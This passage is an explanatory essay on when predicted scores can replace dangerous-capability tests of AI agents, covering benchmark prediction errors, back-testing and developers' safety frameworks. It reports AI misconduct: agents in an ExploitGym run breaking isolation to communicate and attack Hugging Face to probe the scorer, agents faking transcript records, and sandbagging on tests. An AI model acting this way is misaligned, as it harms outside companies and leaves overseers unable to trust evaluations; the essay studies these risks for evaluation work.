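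Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) found the same pattern in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. Their method picks questions that share a lot of information with the full score and little with each other. On seven ordinary benchmarks, using 10% of the questions, its mean error was 1.5 points for models similar to those it was fitted on. When they fitted it to the weakest half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%, the error was 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for a plain random sample. Its rank correlation with the true scores fell from 0.95 to 0.65, so it also ranked the strong models poorly. Bowyer and colleagues took their model results from a set that Zhang and colleagues had prepared, so their study is a check on the conclusion but not on the data.

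They also tested populations with no models from the new model's family, and the mean error stayed at 1.5 points. A model from an unfamiliar developer therefore seems much easier to predict than a model with unfamiliar strength.

The problem is probably smaller for a typical new release than in either experiment. A new frontier model is usually a little better than the best earlier model, whereas these experiments left out every model between the weakest half and the strongest 30%. When Bowyer and colleagues included those models by fitting their method to the weakest 70%, the error fell from 10.5 to 7.6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had a median error below five points when they predicted results for models released after those in their data, but later models are not always stronger.

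Both experiments were also about shortening a single benchmark. Predicting a stronger agent's score on a network attack from other tests is probably no easier. With a long list of questions, the safest remedy is to run a random sample of them on the new agent. That is harder with a 32-step attack, because an agent usually can't attempt step 20 without completing the earlier steps.

A model's capabilities can change between versions that share a name. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. Two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Evaluators should give each version its own row in the score matrix and shouldn't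 assume that an old battery score still applies.

### A skill the battery lacks

A prediction can also fail for an agent of ordinary strength. Suppose hacking requires two skills, carrying out single steps and ordering them correctly. The battery measures only the first skill, but the target score averages both. The numbers below are invented.

| Agent | Single steps | Sequencing | Battery score | Target score |
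|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Old 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Old 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| New 1 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| New 2 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 65 |

Among the old agents, the battery predicts the target perfectly. It predicts a score of 50 for both new agents, which is 15 points too high for one and 15 too low for the other. If an agent becomes dangerous at 55, the prediction misses that New 2 is dangerous. No formula based on the battery alone could separate the new agents, because their battery scores are identical. The evaluators could not have foreseen this from the old results, because the two skills had always risen together.

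Adding a sequencing test to the battery isn't enough by itself, because the old agents' scores don't show how much weight it should get. Giving 90% of the weight to single steps and 10% to sequencing fits those agents perfectly, and so does the reverse. For New 2, the first weighting predicts 53 and the second predicts 77. To choose between them, the evaluators have to run the target test on at least one agent whose single-step and sequencing skills differ. If they run it on New 1 and get 35, the weights must be equal, and the prediction for New 2 becomes 65, which is correct. Adding an agent with uneven skills to the population therefore helps much more than adding another all-round one.

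Mythos Preview may be a real example. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, a trade-press article on AISI's results, the model solved more than 85% of apprentice-level hacking puzzles. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well, and the article describes the models as similar at several levels of difficulty. Yet of the four, only Mythos Preview finished the network attack. AISI notes that even its expert-level puzzles test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

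There are other explanations. When models solve most of the puzzles in a set, their scores can't differ much. The puzzles also had smaller budgets, between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, so success on the network attack may depend more on making good use of a very long run. And small differences in reliability compound over the attack's 32 steps. If any mistake ends the attempt, a model that is 98% reliable per step has a 52% chance of finishing, while one that is 96% reliable has a 27% chance. Evaluators could easily miss a two-point difference on the puzzles.

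Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* supports the idea of a separate skill. Irregular, which evaluates models' cyber capabilities, says that models commonly do well on single tasks such as code generation or network analysis but fail when they have to sequence them, follow a branching operation or recover from their own errors. Its benchmark therefore uses whole scenarios, with attack trees that specify what an agent must achieve before each step becomes possible. The company was introducing its own product, so its account is less independent than a published comparison would be, but its list of integration failures is a useful guide to what a battery of puzzles may not test.

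### Training aimed at the battery

A battery predicts results on a target evaluation because both depend on the same abilities. Training can raise battery scores without changing those abilities, and the earlier relation between battery and target scores then no longer holds.

In the invented score matrix of agents A to D, the predicted network-attack score was 0.75 times the battery average, minus 10. Agent C averaged 60 on the battery and scored 35 on the attack. Suppose its developer trains it on coding problems and hacking puzzles like those in the battery until it averages 80, and nothing else improves. The formula now predicts 50, but the true score is still 35, so the evaluators may get a false alarm.

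Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, so this is the usual direction. shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a benchmark ends up measuring the simplest way to improve scores on it, which is often not the capability it is named after. This can happen without anyone cheating. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that benchmark results influence what developers choose to improve, so developers will train models for a test that becomes important.

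A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities. If C's developer trains it to refuse the battery's puzzles, or to forget the facts they depend on, its battery average might drop from 60 to 40. The formula would then predict 20 on the attack. If the training didn't affect C's performance on the attack, the true score would still be 35, and the prediction would make C look safer than it is. A developer could cause this error in good faith by adding safeguards against whatever the battery tests and then using the same battery to check them.

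Evaluators can make this harder by keeping the battery private and replacing its tasks regularly. Replacing tasks may not reduce accuracy much, since in the Atari study five other games predicted the overall score almost as well as the best five. They can also keep a second set of private tasks that test the same skills. If an agent gains 20 points on the battery and only 2 on the second set, the gain probably comes from training on the battery, and the old formula no longer applies.

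This check wouldn't catch an agent that developers had trained heavily on skills close to the target. Its scores on both sets of battery tasks could stay at 60 while its attack score rose to 55. Detecting this missing-skill problem requires running the target test or a battery task that measures the new skill.

### Able but unwilling

Scores on harmful tasks combine ability and willingness, so an accurate prediction of an agent's score can still miss how dangerous the agent could be. Suppose one agent attempts 25% of the harmful tasks on a test and completes 80% of those, while another attempts all of them and completes 20%. Both score 20%, and a predictor that gives each of them 20% is correct. But if somebody finds a way around the first agent's refusals, its score could rise to 80%, assuming the tasks it refused are no harder than those it attempted, while the second agent's score would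 stay at 20%.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, separate these parts for the particular case of scheming:

P(scheming causes harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

Tests of skill help to estimate the first and last terms. The middle term depends on the model's goals, which a battery of coding and science tests measures poorly if at all. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise their argument and warn that any numbers put into it would very likely be miscalibrated. In 2024 they thought the science was too immature for a developer to base its main safety argument on the middle term being low. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score could reflect deliberate underperformance instead of inability.

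Evaluators can partly correct for refusals by reporting how often an agent attempts a task separately from how often it succeeds when it tries, and by predicting the two rates from different batteries. They can also remove some safeguards before testing. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI switched off the filters that block cyber misuse when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks in July 2026. This did not undo the model's training to refuse.

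### Many agents at once

The same round of testing led to a real attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

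The tasks helped cause the attack. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. METR says that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

METR concluded that the group of agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but gave the others information. An agent working alone would have no reason to do this. METR adds that, without more experiments, it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were. It also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and its staff sometimes took a while to notice those agents' mistakes.

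Single-agent tests would probably have missed this behaviour, though this is an inference from how such tests work. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of making some useful discovery. In ten separate runs, the chance that any agent makes it is about 1%, so a test that averages those runs would almost always record a rate of zero. With 1,200 agents, the chance is about 70% if their chances are independent, and when the agents can communicate, one discovery is enough for all of them to use it.

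Reporting the best of many runs instead of the average would reveal some rare discoveries, but it would not show how agents perform when they divide up the work, because agents in separate runs can't communicate. To measure that, evaluators would have to run groups of different sizes, perhaps 1, 10 and 100 agents, in a secure environment and treat each group as a separate row in the score matrix. The large score matrices for language models have a row for each model or agent, so they contain no data for predicting a group's results.

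A smaller test might measure part of the behaviour. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined it. An evaluator could give one agent access to a board with invented messages from other agents and record whether it accepts an improper request. This precursor test would measure the tendency to join but not what a group could achieve, and nobody knows yet whether it would predict anything about a large group.

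### What the score leaves out

The ExploitGym score depended on whether an agent submitted the right flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target. According to METR, OpenAI's version did not check how the agent had obtained the flag. An agent that attacked an outside company and one that gave up on an impossible task could therefore both have scored zero. Even a perfect predictor of these scores would not have revealed the attack.

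AISI's simulated networks also have no penalty for setting off security alerts. If one agent completes all 32 steps stealthily and another completes them while triggering hundreds of alerts, both get the same score, although only the first might succeed against a company that watches its network. However well a battery predicts the number of steps completed, it can't predict the number of alerts unless somebody records them.

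Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that even when their predictor can estimate a benchmark's score, running the benchmark can reveal the kinds of task a model gets wrong, signs that it trained on the test questions, and its performance on unfamiliar data. For example, AISI knew from its runs that Mythos Preview had got stuck on the computer network in Cooling Tower. A correct prediction of a zero score would not have shown where the model got stuck.

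Evaluators can measure a previously unmeasured behaviour by counting how often it occurs. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did, and found at least 96 (about 7%) in which agents had faked part of the record. Evaluators could enter such a rate in a score matrix like any other result. The new column would be blank for every earlier agent unless someone had kept the old transcripts and searched them.

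Searching is also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days, and its search still missed some of the faked records. METR knew to look for them because the agents had discussed faking at length. An automated search for faked records won't find a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of, so people still have to read some transcripts without a list of things to look for.

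## When can a predicted score replace running the test?

Evaluators can use a predicted score to decide which tests to run first, to spot results that look wrong, or to skip a test. Skipping a test requires much stronger evidence than the other two uses, because evaluators will have no real score to check the prediction against.

Suppose evaluators have ten tests and time for only four before a meeting about a new agent's release. They could start with the tests on which the agent's predicted score is closest to a danger threshold. If one prediction is 15 points too low, they may run that test a week late, but they will still run it. BenchPress's typical error of about five points on ordinary benchmarks would be good enough for choosing the order.

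Predictions can also help identify results that need checking. If an agent is predicted to score 60 on a hacking test but scores 20, perhaps a tool broke, the agent refused, or it held back because it recognised the test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls holding back "sandbagging", and proposes either finding a testing method that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Investigating a false alarm takes a few hours of reading transcripts. But if the agent also held back on the battery, its predicted score would be low too, so its low result would look normal.

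When evaluators skip the test, they have no actual score to check the prediction against and no transcript to read. They need to know how often predictions will miss a dangerous agent, which they can't learn from a low average error.

### Which predictions deserve more trust

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 factors that might make BenchPress more or less accurate on ordinary benchmarks. Eight had a clear effect on both of their measures of error. Predictions were better when:

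- many models had scores on the target benchmark
- another benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target
- the models' scores on the target were close together
- the model had many known scores
- another model had a correlation of at least 0.95 with it
- the model had high scores overall
- the model was a reasoning model
- the matrix included models released not long before it

A new frontier agent's results are easier to predict because it usually has high scores and reasons before it answers. But a new dangerous-capability test makes prediction harder, because it has few earlier results and may not closely resemble any existing test. Removing all of a developer's other models from the data had no clear effect on accuracy, so data from models with a similar pattern of scores seems to matter more than data from the same developer.

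They then trained a small neural network to estimate how wrong each prediction would be, using only information available before anyone runs the benchmark. Some of that information comes from the list above, such as the number of known scores and the strongest correlations. The rest measures how far apart the predictions are when BenchPress, two variants of it and 12 other methods predict the same score.

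This risk estimate separates good predictions from bad ones. The median error was about 4.6 points across all predictions, 3.10 on the most trusted 60%, 2.51 on the most trusted 40% and 1.83 on the most trusted 20%.

The 1.83 is a median, so some errors in that trusted group could have been much larger. The risk estimate also probably favours benchmarks on which all models score about the same, where a small error is weak evidence that the predictions are useful. Safety evaluators most want to predict scores on new tests where agents differ a lot, and those scores are likely to be in the other 80%.

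### Intervals and their guarantee

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also turn the risk estimate into a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true score a stated share of the time. They divide the error of each past prediction by its estimated risk and find the value that 90% of these ratios don't exceed. If that value is 2.5, a new prediction of 50 with an estimated risk of 6 has a margin of 2.5 × 6 = 15 points, so its 90% interval is 35 to 65.

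| Share of true scores the interval should contain | Width (points) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 19.6 |
| 90% | 27.0 |
| 95% | 35.4 |

A 90% interval therefore extends about 13.5 points on either side of the prediction, nearly three times the median error. The intervals get wider when few models have scores on the target benchmark. In a separate experiment on 23 benchmarks, 80% intervals were 32.3 points wide with five known scores, 25.3 with ten and 23.0 with 20. In all three cases, they contained the true score about 80% of the time.

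Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. If nine past errors and one new error all come from the same process, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the other nine. This guarantee holds even if the predictor is bad, but the intervals will be wider.

The argument fails when the new agent differs from the old ones. Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points, which gives a 90% interval of ±13.2 points. The true score should be above the interval 5% of the time. If the predictor underestimates stronger agents by 10 points on average, that rises to 35%. A shift that large is realistic, judging by how badly regression did on stronger models in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's study.

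The BenchPress intervals don't account for such a shift, because the hidden scores used to calibrate them came from models whose other scores were already in the matrix. In the experiment that used only earlier models, the typical error with five known scores ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5 nano to 7.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model with no close neighbour in the matrix, and a model with an unexpected dangerous skill could easily lack one.

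A guarantee that holds on average across agents can still fail for the dangerous ones. If one agent in ten is dangerous, 90% intervals could contain the true score for every safe agent and miss it for every dangerous one.

### How small does the chance of a miss have to be?

Let p be the chance that an agent is dangerous even though the battery predicts that it is safe. Skipping the test has an expected cost of p times the cost of missing a dangerous capability. Assuming that the test would have caught the capability, skipping is worthwhile only if

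p < cost of the test / cost of a miss

If a miss costs 200 times as much as the test, p has to be below 1/200, or 0.5%.

The ratio of 200 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident as severe harm. If a missed capability had a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, its expected cost would be $10 million, which is 200 times the cost of a $50,000 test. If the test were cheaper or the disaster more likely, p would have to be even smaller.

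Here p is the share of agents the battery clears that are actually dangerous, which differs from the miss rate, the share of dangerous agents that it clears. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are dangerous, and the battery misses 10% of those and raises false alarms for 20% of the safe ones. It clears 5 dangerous agents and 760 safe ones, so p is 5/765, or 0.65%, slightly too high to skip the test. If 200 agents were dangerous, the same battery would clear 20 dangerous agents and 640 safe ones, and p would be 3.0%. A battery can therefore become less safe to rely on as models improve and more agents are dangerous, even if its error rates stay the same.

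Showing that p is below 0.5% takes a lot of agents. Suppose a battery has cleared 27 independent models, as many as Zeng and Papailiopoulos used in their time-ordered experiment, and full tests show that none of them was dangerous. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)²⁷

If p were 10.5%, this probability would be 5%. So at 95% confidence, the record shows only that p is below about 10.5%, which is 21 times the 0.5% limit. Showing that p is below the limit would take 598 cleared models with no misses, or about 950 with one miss.

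Related models count for less, because a battery that misses one version of a model will probably miss the next version too. A rough correction for n models in groups of m is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation of misses within a group. If the 27 models were nine groups of three with r = 0.5, they would count as 13.5 independent models, and the upper limit on p would rise from 10.5% to about 20%. The requirement of 598 would become 1,196. The BenchPress matrix has 84 models from 13 developers, 20 of them from OpenAI, and no dangerous-capability test has published results for anything like 598 models.

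A record of no misses can also be worthless as evidence. If evaluators checked a battery on 598 old models that were all far too weak to attack a network, they would find no misses whatever the battery predicted, because there would be no dangerous model to miss. The check has to include a good number of agents that are dangerous or nearly so, and such agents are rare.

### How to back-test a battery

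A back-test applies a prediction rule to past agents and checks what would have happened. To be useful for safety decisions, it should follow these steps:

1. **Fix everything in advance.** Evaluators write down the battery, the predictor, the danger threshold for each target test and the rule for skipping before they look at any target scores.
2. **Use only earlier agents.** They go through the agents in order of release and predict each one from results that were available at the time. This includes choosing the battery, not just fitting the predictor.
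3. **Hold out whole families of tests.** To find out whether the battery could predict a new kind of network attack, they remove every similar network from the data, and not just the one they want to predict.
4. **Report misses separately from average error.** They give the number of dangerous agents, how many of those the battery cleared, and the upper limit on p.
5. **Keep going with new agents.** They record each prediction before running the test, so that nobody can adjust the rule afterwards.

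The first step matters because it is easy to find a rule that would have worked. Suppose the data contain ten dangerous agents and a rule has a 20% chance of missing each one. It then has an 11% chance of catching all ten by luck. If evaluators try 20 such rules with independent results, there is a 90% chance that at least one catches all ten. Apollo Research searched through many pairs of thresholds, which was a sensible way to check whether its precursor tests gave any useful warning but would be a poor way to choose a rule for later use.

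Separate reporting matters because the method with the smaller average error can be more dangerous. A method that is off by 4 points on average might clear three of ten dangerous agents, while one that always predicts too high a score might be off by 7 points and clear none. Evaluators should also compare the battery with a simple rule, such as assuming that a new agent will do as well as the best earlier one. If the battery clears more dangerous agents than that rule does, it has to save enough tests to justify the extra risk.

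BenchPress's time-ordered experiment meets part of this standard, but it didn't use a fixed battery or count misses at a danger threshold.

### Safeguards for evaluators who skip tests

Evaluators who skip a test lose the data that would show whether skipping it was a mistake. They can recover some of that data by running a random sample of the tests they would otherwise skip. If they only check agents that look suspicious, they won't learn how wrong the predictions are for agents that look safe.

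Random checks are poor at finding rare misses. If 2% of skipped tests would have revealed a dangerous agent, and evaluators go back and run a random ten of every 100, each batch of ten has only an 18% chance of including a miss. The checks are much better at showing that predictions have drifted. If errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of ten errors has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a 10-point shift in the average would stand out. Evaluators should therefore record how far off each prediction was, not just whether it missed a dangerous agent.

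Evaluators also need to reselect the battery regularly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted results for the newest third of their models better with data from the middle third than with data from the oldest third. But the record of misses applies only to the old battery, and a battery that changes every six months may never build up a record of 598 models. Evaluators would therefore have to rerun the back-test on old agents after each change.

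Finally, evaluators should always run the test when the predicted score is near the threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold on the network attack was 55. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, the predicted score must be at least 21 points below the threshold, or 34 at most, to keep the chance of a miss under 0.5%. But the errors in BenchPress are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve. With one common heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) and the same standard deviation, the margin grows to 27 points and the limit falls to 28. Agent D's predicted score of 50 is above both limits, so Agent D would need the real test.

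With margins like these, evaluators can skip some tests without data from 598 past models, but they must assume that the prediction errors follow a particular distribution and that the new agent resembles the old ones. Skipping is therefore easiest to defend for a weak agent, such as a small model that scores well below many fully tested agents on everything, and hardest to defend for the strongest new agent.

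### What developers' safety frameworks say

Most large developers have a framework that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, April 2025), a report from an industry body, notes that evaluations vary widely in cost and in the strength of the evidence they give. Several frameworks deal with this by using cheap tests to decide when fuller ones are needed. Developers run these cheap tests on the model itself, so the tests are closer to precursor evaluations than to scores predicted from a matrix.

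Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to letting lighter checks replace full assessments. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the model, it first looks at information such as size and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the relevant level. Google requires a new full assessment only if the version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the earlier case for its safety.

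Skipping the test is reasonable here because the closest earlier agent has already had the full assessment. It still carries some risk, because even a new version of the same model can gain a dangerous skill, as Claude Mythos Preview seems to have done with Cooling Tower. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. It says it may adjust them or test more often if progress is too fast for its safety buffer.

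OpenAI's rules are more explicit about what an automated test can establish. Under OpenAI's governance framework, models take automated proxy tests before release, with performance levels fixed in advance. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI then adds evidence such as testing by human experts and expensive evaluations by outside organisations. The Preparedness Framework also calls for periodic "deeper dives", a form of back-test, to validate the automated tests.

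A low score can rule out a capability only if the test brings out the model's full ability. OpenAI treats results from a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolds may appear later. A low score therefore needs a safety margin before it can rule out a capability, and OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were.

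In a recent cyber example, OpenAI used early results to decide how carefully to handle GPT-6 Astra, but ran more tests before deciding its capability level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that preliminary evaluation results in August 2026 were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out its Critical level. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after additional evaluations, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

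The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a developer's policy that METR hosts on its website, relies more heavily on benchmarks. Only the policy's lighter measures apply as long as the developer's best models score below set limits on simple benchmarks and have no special training on biological data. Otherwise the full "Frontier Measures" apply. The policy calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and sets the limits low for that reason. This is the case described above, in which a developer's models are well behind agents that others have already tested.

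These rules are also changing quickly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. When a threshold changes, an agent that counted as safe may now count as dangerous, so evaluators have to recalculate the battery's record of misses. They can do that only if they kept the actual scores, not just a list of which agents passed.
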